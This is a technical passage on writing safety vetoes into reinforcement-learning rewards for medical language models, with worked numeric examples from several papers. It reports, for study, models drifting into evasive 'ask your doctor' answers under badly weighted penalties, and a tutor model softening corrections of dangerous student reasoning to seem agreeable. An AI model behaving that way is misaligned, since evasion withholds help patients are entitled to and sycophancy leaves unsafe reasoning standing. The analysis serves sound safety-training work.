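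How a developer trains the guardrail also shifts this balance. Khosravi and colleagues trained some of their guardrails with GRPO, using a reward that subtracted 1.0 for calling an unsafe case safe and 0.3 for each risk flagged by mistake. For ShieldGemma-2B, a small content filter, this raised sensitivity from 95.3% to 98.4% and the false-positive rate from 15.4% to 40.1%. On their test set, the trained filter caught about 12 more unsafe prescriptions and blocked about 86 more safe ones. The same reward reduced false alarms on some other models, so a developer can't predict the balance from the penalties alone.

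Training and release may need different thresholds because errors have different consequences in each. At release, a false block deprives one person of an answer, and a good replacement can make up for much of that. In training, a false block also changes the model. Suppose the check correctly vetoes the warm yes to the warfarin question but also vetoes the answer that explains the bleeding risk and suggests a safer option. Both get a reward of −1, while "ask your doctor" still gets 0.5 and the curt no 0.4. The advantages are then −1.00 for both vetoed answers, +1.07 for "ask your doctor" and +0.93 for the curt no. The update discourages the best answer as strongly as the most dangerous one and pushes the model towards evasion.

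Missing a harmful answer in training also does damage, but a release check that misses different kinds of harm may still stop similar answers later. This is a reason to veto only fairly clear cases in training and use a lower, more cautious threshold at release, provided that patients get a replacement when an answer is blocked.

Precision will also differ between training and release. If a developer chooses risky prompts for training, perhaps 20% of the sampled answers are dangerous. At the 0.5 threshold, the hypothetical guardrail would then catch 1,800 of 2,000 dangerous answers and block 240 of 8,000 acceptable ones, for a precision of 88%. At release, three out of four of its vetoes would be wrong. The developer has to measure the error rates at both stages, and again after training, because a model trained against the guardrail produces different answers from those first used to test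 the guardrail.

### Testing the check before it gets a veto

The test should start with answers from the model that the guardrail will judge. Two physicians should label each answer independently, using the written criterion and the patient's record but without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The developer should report how well the first two agree on the veto criteria alone. The physicians who labelled Geng and colleagues' benchmark reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But that figure covers the whole benchmark, and only 230 of its 5,505 comparisons concern safety. In Khosravi and colleagues' study, five medical students checked about a tenth of the cases and agreed almost perfectly on the verdicts, but this doesn't show that experienced physicians would have agreed with them.

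Finding missed harms takes a lot of physician labeling. In the invented example, the guardrail lets 9,613 answers through and 10 of them are dangerous, so physicians who label a random 1,000 of these should expect to find one. If they find none, the estimated sensitivity is 100%, and if they find two, it is 82%. A developer therefore needs a second test set of deliberately dangerous answers, written with clinicians, to measure sensitivity. Ordinary answers are still the right ones for measuring the false-positive rate, because they have the mix of topics and wording that the guardrail will check in use.

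Many of the dangerous answers should be paired with a case in which the same answer is harmless. For example, the guardrail should block "yes, ibuprofen is fine" for a patient on warfarin but pass it for a healthy patient who takes no other drugs. Khosravi and colleagues swapped whole profiles between patients but kept the original labels. Their models' verdicts changed, which shows that the models used the profiles, but not that the new verdicts were right. Changing only one fact and having a physician label the new case tests both whether the guardrail uses that fact and whether its verdict is right.

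Developers need to measure a guardrail's miss rate separately for each rare, severe harm. A guardrail could catch 90 of 100 dangerous answers and still miss every lethal dose if there were only a few of them. Even if it catches all $n$ test examples of a harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for that harm is about $3/n$. Khosravi and colleagues' test set has 26 cases of bleeding risk, so catching all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 11%. To show with the same confidence that the guardrail misses fewer than 1% of such cases, a developer would have to test about 300 and find no misses.

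Every published rate should come with a confidence interval. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 dangerous answers, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. For the reward model's 87.39% on 230 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 91%.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but cases about the same drug are not. Khosravi and colleagues kept whole drugs out of training, which is the right way to test whether a guardrail can handle a drug it has never seen. But all 729 of their test cases concern only 11 drugs. If we treat the cases as independent, the interval for the best model's 96.0% sensitivity is about 94% to 98%. If the model is weak on one drug in ten, testing a different 11 drugs could move the result outside that interval. A developer should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole drugs rather than single cases, and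 should test more than 11 drugs.

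## Writing the veto into the reward

When the guardrail judges an answer dangerous, the training program has to turn that verdict into a number. It can change the answer's reward before GRPO compares the answers in the group, or change the advantage afterwards. In both cases, the formula determines whether a dangerous answer scores below every safe one and how the veto affects the safe answers in the same group.

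### Replacing the weighted sum

Lai and colleagues replace the reward. Their judge gives each turn eight scores, from −5 (critically poor) to +5 (excellent), and the program checks three of those scores before it adds anything up:

$$R_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if } S_{\text{safety}} < 0 \\ -0.75 & \text{otherwise, if } S_{\text{reasoning}} < 0 \text{ or } S_{\text{accuracy}} < 0 \\ \dfrac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{5 \sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

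The weights $w_i$ are 1.0 for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy, 0.8 for information gathering, 0.7 for completeness and for faithfulness to expert standards, and 0.5 for empathy and humility. They add up to 6.2, so the program divides the weighted sum by 31 (5 × 6.2) to keep the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose the judge gives the warm yes to the warfarin question −2 for safety and +5 for everything else. Without the veto, its reward would be

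$$\frac{1.0 \times (-2) + 5.2 \times 5}{31} = \frac{24}{31} \approx 0.77.$$

The veto is meant to prevent this averaging-out. Even the worst possible safety score, −5, would only lower the reward to 0.68. A careful judge would also mark the answer down for accuracy, but scores of −2 for both safety and accuracy would still leave a reward of 0.55. With the veto, the reward is −1.0 in all three cases.

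The veto also has to give a dangerous turn a lower reward than any turn that passes. The worst turn that can pass scores 0 on safety, reasoning and accuracy and −5 on the other five dimensions. Those five have a combined weight of 3.2, so the reward is −16/31, or about −0.52. This is above both penalties, so the order holds with these weights. But if a developer added dimensions such as tone or brevity until the non-critical ones carried more than three quarters of the total weight, a safe but useless turn could score below −0.75, and the model would get a higher reward for giving wrong information.

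The reward drops sharply when the safety score falls below zero. A turn with a safety score of 0 and full marks elsewhere earns 0.84, while the same turn with a safety score of −1 earns −1.0. That one-point difference in the judge's score changes the reward by 1.84, out of a possible range of 2. All negative safety scores produce the same reward, so a slightly careless remark and a recommendation of a lethal dose both earn −1.0. A developer who uses this formula should check how often the judge's score switches between 0 and −1 when it scores the same turn twice.

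The reward also determines which turns the system can reuse as examples. Lai and colleagues store high-reward turns in a repository, and the program later retrieves the most relevant ones and adds them to the doctor model's prompt as suggestions. The warm "yes" could have qualified as an example with a reward of 0.77, but a reward of −1.0 excludes it.

### A veto on one turn in a long conversation

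A veto that works within a turn can fail over a whole conversation. Lai and colleagues describe the aim of training as maximising the cumulative reward, and at the end of each conversation they add a diagnosis reward of 1.0 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Suppose a training program simply adds up these rewards. A ten-turn conversation with nine excellent turns at 0.8, one dangerous turn at −1.0 and a correct diagnosis totals 7.2. A safe conversation with ten decent turns at 0.6 and a correct diagnosis totals 7.0. The dangerous conversation therefore earns more reward, even though the veto worked as written.

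If the developer adds up rewards across a conversation, high scores on other turns can outweigh the veto on a dangerous one. The developer can prevent this by comparing only single turns with each other, or by letting one dangerous turn veto the whole conversation. Clipping, rescaling or adding another reward after the veto can also undo it, so the developer has to check that the worst safe case still scores higher than the best vetoed one in the final reward used in the update.

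### Subtracting a penalty for each violation

Geng and colleagues keep the quality score and subtract from it:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3$$

$S_1$ is the weighted score on the ordinary criteria, with a maximum of 1. $S_2$ is the number of bonus criteria that the answer meets, and $\alpha$ is the value of each. $S_3$ is the number of veto criteria that the answer violates. The clip keeps the quality part between 0 and $1+\beta$, so an answer that already has full marks can still gain up to $\beta$ from bonuses.

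They set $\lambda \geq 1+\beta$ so that one violation "strictly dominates any potential utility gain", but this isn't quite true at equality. For example, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, a perfect answer with one violation earns 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, the same as a safe answer that meets no criterion. If the third answer in the group is good and earns 1.0, GRPO gives the dangerous answer and the worthless one the same advantage, −0.71. With $\lambda = 2$, the dangerous answer's advantage falls to −1.18 and the worthless one's rises to −0.09. So $\lambda$ has to be greater than $1+\beta$, preferably by a clear margin.

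Geng and colleagues clip the quality score before subtracting the penalty. If they subtracted first and then clipped the result at 0, every dangerous answer would get the same reward as a worthless safe one, however large $\lambda$ was.

They use a different rule, a lexicographic ranking, to decide which of two answers is better overall. The answer with fewer violations wins. If the two have the same number, the one with the higher $S_1$ wins, and the bonuses only break remaining ties. Under this rule, no amount of quality can make up for an extra violation, and there is no need for $\lambda$.

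The reward reproduces only part of this ranking. With $\lambda > 1+\beta$, an answer with fewer violations always earns more. But bonuses, which only break ties in the ranking, can outweigh ordinary quality in the reward. If each bonus is worth 0.1, an answer with $S_1 = 0.7$ and three bonuses earns 1.0 and beats an answer with $S_1 = 0.9$ and no bonuses, although the ranking places the second answer higher. The veto is just as strong, but a model trained on this reward may learn to add empathy and make its answers less complete, which a reviewer using the ranking would judge to be worse.

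### Multiplying by zero

A veto can also be a factor. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, train a model to write a counsellor's next reply from the transcript and video of a session. Their outcome reward is

$$r_{\text{outcome}} = r_{\text{safety}} \times (0.05\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.70\, r_{\text{content}} + 0.10\, r_{\text{diversity}} + 0.15\, r_{\text{empathy}}),$$

where $r_{\text{safety}}$ is 1 if the reply passes every safety check and 0 if it fails any. The other four scores lie between 0 and 1. The content score, which has most of the weight, measures how closely the reply resembles what the real counsellor said next.

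The safety check has two steps. First, a judge decides whether the conversation calls for no action, a safety assessment or immediate support. The second step checks whether the reply provides that level of support and contains nothing harmful. The check can therefore veto a reply for an omission, such as never asking a suicidal client whether he is safe, even if the reply is sympathetic.

The model also writes down its understanding of the client and a plan before it replies, and a further factor lowers the reward if these don't fit together:

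$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{outcome}} \times (0.5 + 0.5\, r_{\text{consistency}})$$

The consistency score is the lower of two judgements, one on whether the plan suits the client and one on whether the reply carries out the plan. A safe reply with an outcome reward of 0.5 and a weak consistency score of 0.3 earns 0.325. An unsafe reply earns 0 whatever its consistency score, because both formulas use multiplication. If the consistency score were an added bonus instead, an unsafe reply that faithfully carried out a bad plan would still earn some reward.

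A safe reply earns 0 only if it scores 0 on all four qualities, so in practice nearly every safe reply beats every unsafe one. But this works only if the other scores can't be negative. Suppose a developer multiplied the weighted sum from Lai and colleagues, which can go down to −0.52 for a safe turn, by a safety gate. A dangerous turn would earn 0 and rank above a clumsy but safe turn that scored −0.3.

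### What GRPO does with the penalty

In GRPO, the effect of a penalty depends on the other rewards in the group. The table shows a group of four answers in which three safe ones earn 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the guardrail vetoes the fourth. Only the reward for the vetoed answer changes from row to row.

| Reward of the vetoed answer | Its advantage | Safe answer at 0.6 | Safe answer at 0.7 | Safe answer at 0.8 |
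|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.69 | +0.24 | +0.56 | +0.88 |
| −1.0 | −1.72 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.71 |
| −10 | −1.73 | +0.56 | +0.58 | +0.60 |
| No vetoed answer in the group | | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |

With a penalty of −1.0, the update reinforces the weakest safe answer instead of discouraging it, as it did with the curt "no" in the first warfarin example. If the weakest safe answer is a bare "ask your doctor", the model learns to be evasive.

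The table also shows that changing the penalty from 0 to −10 lowers the vetoed answer's advantage only from −1.69 to −1.73, because the penalty also increases the standard deviation by which the program divides. No answer in a group of $G$ can get an advantage below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 for a group of four and −3 for a group of ten. The harsher penalty does, however, shrink the gap between the best and weakest safe answers, which is 2.45 without a vetoed answer, 0.27 with a penalty of −1.0 and 0.04 with a penalty of −10. At −10, the model learns to avoid the dangerous answer but learns almost nothing about which safe answer is best. A developer who uses a reward veto should therefore choose the mildest penalty that still keeps the answers in the right order.

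The push against each dangerous answer also weakens as they become more common. If the guardrail vetoes $k$ answers out of $G$ with the same penalty, and the safe answers all have the same reward, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{vetoed}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{safe}} = +\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

In a group of four, a vetoed answer gets −1.73 if it is the only one vetoed, but only −0.58 if three are vetoed. In the second case, the single safe answer gets +1.73, which pushes the model strongly towards that answer whether or not it is good.

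The size of this distortion depends on how often the guardrail vetoes an answer. If each answer has a 20% chance of a veto, independently of the others, 59% of groups of four contain at least one vetoed answer. Once training has brought the chance down to 1%, only 4% of groups do, and the program is mostly comparing safe answers with each other again. The evasiveness that the model learned early in training may then fade. But false blocks can keep the problem going. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 3% of acceptable answers would affect about 11% of groups of four and 26% of groups of ten, even after the model had stopped writing dangerous answers.

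### When the guardrail vetoes the whole group

If all four answers earn −1.0, the average is also −1.0, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from this group's rewards, and the result would be the same if all four answers earned −100.

Such groups come from the questions on which the model most needs to improve. If it answers yes to the warfarin question 90% of the time, the guardrail vetoes every answer in 66% of groups of four and 35% of groups of ten. Many training programs, including those of Zheng and colleagues and Song and colleagues, also penalize the model for drifting from the starting model. In a group with zero advantages, only this penalty affects the update, and if the starting model gave the dangerous answers, the penalty moves the model back toward them.

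Letting the reward vary between vetoed answers avoids the zeros but can reinforce dangerous answers. In Geng and colleagues' formula, a dangerous answer keeps its quality score. Suppose all four answers have one violation each and quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting $\lambda$ from every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever $\lambda$ is. The update most strongly reinforces the best-written dangerous answer, which is the one most likely to persuade a patient.

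Lai and colleagues' two penalties have a milder version of this problem. If two turns are unsafe and two are safe but inaccurate, the rewards are −1.0, −1.0, −0.75 and −0.75, and the inaccurate turns get an advantage of +1. Preferring a harmless mistake to a dangerous one is reasonable, but the update still makes inaccurate turns more likely.

A developer can keep the useful part of Geng and colleagues' gradation by dropping the quality score whenever an answer has a violation, so that a vetoed answer earns only $-\lambda S_3$. An answer with one violation would still beat an answer with two, but higher quality would no longer raise a vetoed answer's reward. If all the answers were vetoed with the same number of violations, the advantages would be zero again.

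More samples for the same question also help, since the group is then more likely to contain a safe answer. If 90% of answers are dangerous, a group of 16 contains at least one safe answer 81% of the time, compared with 34% for a group of four. Starting with a model that already gives some safe answers often takes less compute. Zheng et al. and Song et al. both do this by training their models to imitate worked examples before any reinforcement learning.

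### Putting the veto into the advantage

T²-GRPO, Song and colleagues' method for training a dementia caregiver model, overrides the advantage without changing the rewards. The program first calculates a performance advantage from five rewards. A judge scores the whole conversation for three of them, which are progress with the task, respect for the patient, and the patient's condition at the end. The other two are based on the simulated patient's distress and resistance, which the program rates from 0 to 3 after every turn. A turn that lowers distress from 3 to 1 earns 2 points, and one that raises it from 1 to 2 loses a point.

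For each reward, the program ranks the $N$ conversations in the group and converts the ranks to a scale from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{CRank}(x_i) = 2 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{rank}(x_i) - 1}{N - 1} - 1$$

Conversations with equal scores share the middle rank. This suits the turn rewards, because most turns leave the patient's distress unchanged. If nine of ten conversations score 0 on a turn and one scores 1, the ordinary GRPO formula gives the nine an advantage of −0.33 for having done nothing wrong. The rank formula gives them −0.11, so it reduces the problem without removing it. (For turn rewards, the program ranks only conversations that are still going. If one is left, the formula divides zero by zero, and the code needs a rule for that case.)

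The performance advantage at turn $t$ is the sum of the three conversation ranks plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the two turn ranks. The veto then overrides it:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A^{\text{perf}}_{i,t} & \text{if conversation } i \text{ has no violation} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

Song and colleagues claim that a violating conversation always gets a lower advantage than any clean one in its group. Each of the five ranks can be as low as −1, so the lowest possible performance advantage is $-(3 + 2\alpha)$, or −5 with their setting of $\alpha = 1$. They use $\lambda = 16$, so the claim is correct by a wide margin. It would fail for a developer who copied the value of 5 from the paper's comparison methods, which treat the safety penalty as an ordinary deduction, because a violating conversation could then tie with a clean one that came last in all five rankings.

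Because $-\lambda$ doesn't depend on the rest of the group, every turn gets −16 even when all ten conversations contain a violation, and the update makes all ten less likely. Good turns later in a conversation also can't offset a violation, though they could in the sum of turn rewards above. But a harmless greeting gets the same −16 as the dangerous turn that followed it, so the model needs many conversations to learn which turn caused the penalty.

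The signal from a group without any safe conversation is also limited because it contains no example of what the caregiver should have said. When an update makes some answers less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model says yes to the warfarin question in 99% of its answers, an update against four wordings of yes mostly makes other wordings of yes more likely. The safe answers gain a little each time, and the gain grows as they become more common. A fixed negative advantage therefore keeps training from stalling completely, but it doesn't replace safe examples.

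### How large the fixed penalty should be

The program doesn't divide $-\lambda$ by a standard deviation, as it would a reward penalty, so $-\lambda$ reaches the update at full size. At the start of an update, a vetoed turn pushes the model more than three times as hard as the worst clean turn, but two limits keep this from damaging the model.

One limit is the clipping rule that GRPO takes from an older method called PPO. For each token (a word or part of a word), the program compares its probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it. If a token has a negative advantage, training stops pushing its probability down once it has fallen by more than 20%, and can resume only with fresh samples. $\lambda$ therefore affects how fast a vetoed token reaches that limit more than how far its probability can fall.

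Song and colleagues also limit the update as a whole, scaling it down when its total size exceeds a fixed value. When a batch contains many violations at −16, they account for most of the total, and scaling it down also shrinks the contribution of the clean conversations. As with a reward of −10 in ordinary GRPO, too heavy a penalty keeps the model from learning much about quality. Song and colleagues' formula would keep its ordering with any $\lambda$ above 5, so a developer could try 6 or 8 before going as high as 16.

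### Ranking safe answers against dangerous ones

In T²-GRPO, a vetoed conversation loses its performance advantage but still counts in the ranking that determines the other conversations' advantages. Suppose that on one of the five rewards, a dangerous conversation scores 0.9 and three safe ones score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. When all four are ranked, the safe ones get +0.33, −0.33 and −1. If the program ranked only the safe conversations, they would get +1, 0 and −1.

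In ordinary GRPO, a reward veto gives an answer a very low reward, which raises the relative scores of the other answers in its group. Here, the vetoed answer keeps its high scores and lowers the others' relative scores instead. This could happen often in dementia care, since agreeing to a patient's unsafe plan is a quick way to calm her. A caregiver who says "alright, go ahead" to a second dose may lower distress and resistance more than one who gently refuses. In the extreme case, nine smooth but dangerous conversations outrank the group's only safe, clumsy one on all five rewards, and the safe one gets −5.

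The formulas compare as follows. The table assumes the published settings where there are any.

| Source | What the veto does | Best value with a safety violation | Worst value without a veto | If every answer has a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Replaces the turn's reward | −1.0 | −0.52 | All advantages are zero |
| Geng and colleagues | Subtracts $\lambda$ per violation from the reward | $1 + \beta - \lambda$ | 0 | With equal violations, reinforces the better-written answers |
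| Zheng and colleagues | Multiplies the reward by zero | 0 | 0, usually more | All advantages are zero |
| Song and colleagues | Replaces the advantage | −16 | −5 | Discourages all of them |

### Dropping or replacing vetoed answers

A developer could instead use the veto as a filter, removing vetoed answers from the group before calculating advantages. The three safe answers in the earlier example would then get their undistorted advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the update would once again discourage the evasive one. But the dangerous answer would get no advantage value, so the model would learn to avoid it only indirectly, as better answers gained probability. On a question where the model nearly always answers dangerously, few answers would remain to learn from.

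Replacing rejected answers has the same weakness, because the model gets no training signal from the rejections. The program can keep sampling until it has four safe answers, which takes about five samples on average if 20% are dangerous but 40 if 90% are. Shielding has the same problem when the learner's unsafe action is credited with the safe substitute's reward. The program could instead insert a safe answer written by a clinician. That gives the model the example it lacks, but GRPO's update assumes the model wrote the answers itself, and the model may have assigned the clinician's wording a very low probability. It is simpler to use such answers in a separate round of imitation training before reinforcement learning.

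A better combination is to compare the safe answers only with each other and give each vetoed answer a fixed negative advantage. The model then learns which answers are dangerous and which safe answers are best. None of the four papers tests this version, so a developer should compare it with an ordinary reward veto before relying on it.

The fixed penalty can be much smaller than 16, because standardised advantages stay in a narrow range. If at least one answer in a group of $G$ is dangerous, no safe answer's advantage can fall below $-\sqrt{G-2}$, which is −1.41 for a group of four and −2.83 for a group of ten. A penalty of 3 is enough for both group sizes.

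When only one answer is safe, the formula gives it an advantage of zero because there are no other safe answers to compare it with. The pseudocode below gives it +1 instead, on the view that even a mediocre safe answer should be encouraged when all the others are dangerous.

```
PENALTY = 3.0     # must exceed sqrt(G - 2)

for each prompt in the batch:
    answers = G samples from the policy

    for each answer i:
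        vetoed[i] = guardrail(prompt, patient_record, answers[i])
        if not vetoed[i]:
            quality[i] = judge(prompt, answers[i])

    safe = the quality scores of all answers not vetoed

    for each answer i:
        if vetoed[i]:
            advantage[i] = -PENALTY
        else if safe has only one entry:
            advantage[i] = 1.0
        else:
            advantage[i] = (quality[i] - mean(safe)) / (std(safe) + 0.00000001)

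    record the prompt and how many answers the guardrail vetoed

update the policy with all answers and advantages
```

The guardrail runs before the quality judge, so the program does not score the style of an answer it has already rejected. The record at the end of the loop shows which prompts keep producing groups with no safe answer. Clinicians should write examples for those prompts after checking that the guardrail was right to veto the answers.

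## Choosing between a veto, a weighted penalty and a constraint

With a veto, high quality cannot make up for danger in any single answer. A weighted penalty and a constraint are softer. A weighted penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of an answer's danger score from its quality score, so a dangerous answer can still outscore a safer one if its quality is high enough. A constraint limits the average danger of the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weight on danger until the model meets the limit.

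### A fixed price for danger

A weighted penalty scores an answer as $R - \nu C$, where $R$ is its helpfulness and $C$ is its cost, a measure of danger. In the invented example below, a positive cost means the answer is dangerous and a negative cost means it is safe.

| Answer to the warfarin question | Helpfulness | Cost | Score at ν = 0.1 | Score at ν = 0.5 | Score at ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
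| Warm yes, with dosing advice | 5 | +2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| No, with the bleeding risk explained | 4 | −2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| "Ask your doctor" and nothing more | 0 | −8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The best answer ranks first only if the weight $\nu$ is between 0.25 and 0.67. Below that range the dangerous answer ranks first, and above it the evasive answer does, because the formula rewards answers for being safer than necessary. Another question would have a different range.

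Geng and colleagues' formula also subtracts a penalty, but it counts whole violations, so a large enough weight makes it a veto. If the penalty instead depends on how far an answer exceeds the limit, no weight makes it a veto for every answer, because the penalty is close to zero when an answer barely exceeds the limit.

### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced the constraint to language-model training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward.) Their crowdworkers ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The first ranking trains a reward model. The second, with the safety labels, trains a separate cost model by minimising

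$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big),$$

averaged over pairs in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model to rank answers, and the other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The cost model therefore has a fixed danger line, which a model trained only on rankings lacks.

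Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a rule for every answer: maximise helpfulness while keeping $C \le 0$ each time. They then relax it, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer, and require only that the average cost plus a margin $d$ stay at or below zero:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

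Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $J_R$ for its average helpfulness. To enforce the limit, the program solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is again a price for danger, but now the program sets it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives the update rule as

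$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k).$$

The developer sets a limit on the average cost instead of guessing the penalty weight $\lambda$. Starting from $\lambda = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight rises to 1.22 if the average cost is 2 points over the limit and falls to 0.82 if it is 2 points under.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. The tests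 covered general harms in single-turn conversations, so they provide little evidence about medical advice.

### How a safe average can hide dangerous answers

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a constraint limits the average cost, very safe answers can compensate for dangerous ones. If a safe answer has a cost of −10 and an unsafe one +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe.

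They found the same pattern in a model that Dai and colleagues released. Its average cost on a test set was −12.50, far below the limit, but only 90.58% of its answers were below the limit. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 judged just 51.16% of its answers safe.

Their remedy is to penalise only the part of the cost above zero:

$$R - \lambda \max(C, 0)$$

Safe answers are then ranked by helpfulness alone, so extra caution adds no reward. In the table above, any $\lambda$ greater than 0.5 would put the explained no first, and the evasive answer would never overtake it, however large $\lambda$ became. The penalty also grows with severity, so a lethal dose is penalised more than a minor error. Their method raised the share of answers within the limit to 96.08%, and the share that GPT-4 judged safe to 72.03%. Some dangerous answers still receive only a small penalty. One with a helpfulness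 of 5 and a cost of +0.1 would beat the explained no unless $\lambda$ exceeded 10.

Other researchers have proposed stricter constraints than a limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which provides a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A simpler repair is to score an answer 1 if the guardrail flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the violation rate, and safe answers can't offset dangerous ones. But if warfarin questions make up 1% of the prompts, the model could answer every one of them dangerously and still meet a 1% limit. A developer who uses a constraint should therefore set a separate limit for each serious harm.

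### A risk limit for each patient

In *RES-MR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to recommend a set of drugs for a hospital patient, with limits that vary by patient. They argue that a robust young person with high blood pressure may tolerate aggressive treatment that would be unsafe for a frail older one.

To set a patient's limit, $B$, the program first averages the risk features of drugs that a medical database lists as contraindicated for her conditions. A drug's risk score is its similarity to this average, and $B$ is the 90th percentile of the scores of the drugs she was prescribed earlier.

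Past prescriptions may not reliably show what a patient can tolerate now. If a patient took ibuprofen for years before starting warfarin, her history includes a drug that has since become dangerous for her, which could raise her limit. If a patient's history has nine or fewer drugs, the limit is the score of the riskiest one.

The reward is a weighted compromise:

$$R = (1-\rho) R_e - \rho R_s$$

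$R_e$ rewards agreement with what the doctors prescribed and with the kinds of drug indicated for the patient. $R_s$ combines the share of drug pairs that interact with the average amount by which the drugs exceed the limit $B$. One risky drug has little effect on that average because patients in the main dataset received about 15 drugs per visit. A drug 0.3 over the limit would add only 0.02 before weighting.

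The weight is $\rho = \sigma(\bar J - \tau)$, where $\bar J$ is the model's recent accuracy and $\tau$ is a threshold that starts at 0.2 and rises during training. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, $\rho$ doesn't respond to violations. Wang and colleagues want strict safety terms to take effect only once the model is accurate enough, but $\rho$ barely changes with accuracy. With $\tau$ at 0.2, it is 0.45 for a model with zero accuracy and 0.52 for one with an accuracy of 0.28, about what the trained model reached. If accuracy then stalls while $\tau$ keeps rising, the weight on safety falls.

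To stop high accuracy from outweighing danger, the program also clips rewards. If any drug in a set reaches or exceeds the patient's limit, the set's reward can be at most one standard deviation above the group's mean. A dangerous set can still earn the highest reward in its group. If such a set earns 0.9 and three safe ones earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, clipping lowers the 0.9 to 0.75, and the dangerous set's advantage only falls from 1.65 to 1.57.

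RES-MR has something close to a veto for invented drugs and output-format errors. A set with either fault gets a fixed reward of −100, whatever its other merits. The penalty for naming a drug that doesn't exist is therefore much harsher than the penalty for recommending a real one that could harm the patient.

There is a clinical reason for treating real drugs more softly. In one of the published cases, a patient recovering from surgery is at risk of both stroke and bleeding, and the model advises restarting warfarin once the bleeding is under control. A veto on every drug that raises the risk of bleeding would rule out warfarin and leave the stroke risk untreated. When Wang and colleagues set the safety penalties very high, accuracy collapsed because the model avoided prescribing. With their chosen settings, about 10% of the recommended drug pairs in the main dataset still interacted. The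 target shouldn't be zero, because doctors can manage many interactions by monitoring the patient, but the 10% figure doesn't distinguish manageable interactions from deadly ones.

### What a veto prevents

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to discourage its model from trading safety for friendliness. The model tutors groups of medical students by asking questions during simulated ward rounds. When the reward emphasised friendliness or a pleasant tone, the tutor could become too agreeable, and it sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student had proposed a dangerous medical inference. The veto gives a large negative reward to any reply that leaves unsafe reasoning uncorrected, however kind the reply is.

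He and colleagues observed this behaviour but don't report how often the tutor softened corrections before or after they added the veto. In a separate experiment, a version trained without the veto scored lower for medical professionalism and safety, but that score covers much more than softened corrections. They didn't test whether a heavier weight on safety would have solved the problem. Their account is a good reason to look for this kind of trade, but it doesn't show that only a veto can prevent it.

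They report that the veto fired on 8–12% of sampled replies early in training and on under 2% later, and they take the drop as a sign that the model had learned the boundaries. But the veto also covers factual errors and malformed output, and they name malformed dialogue structure as one of the two main causes of early vetoes. Some of the drop may therefore reflect better formatting.

### What a veto cannot promise

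Training with a veto makes dangerous answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Song and colleagues found a violation in 2.1% of their test conversations. The tutor trained by He and colleagues got simulated students to correct a planted unsafe or unethical proposal in 88.6% of trials. Some of the failures may be due to the simulated student rather than the tutor, since a trial counted as a success only if the student admitted the error and revised the statement in the next turn. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model answers.

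A veto also leaves room for trades between answers. Suppose a model can write detailed answers that earn 0.9 each, except that 2% contain a dangerous error it can't foresee and earn −1. The average reward is

$$0.98 \times 0.9 + 0.02 \times (-1) \approx 0.86.$$

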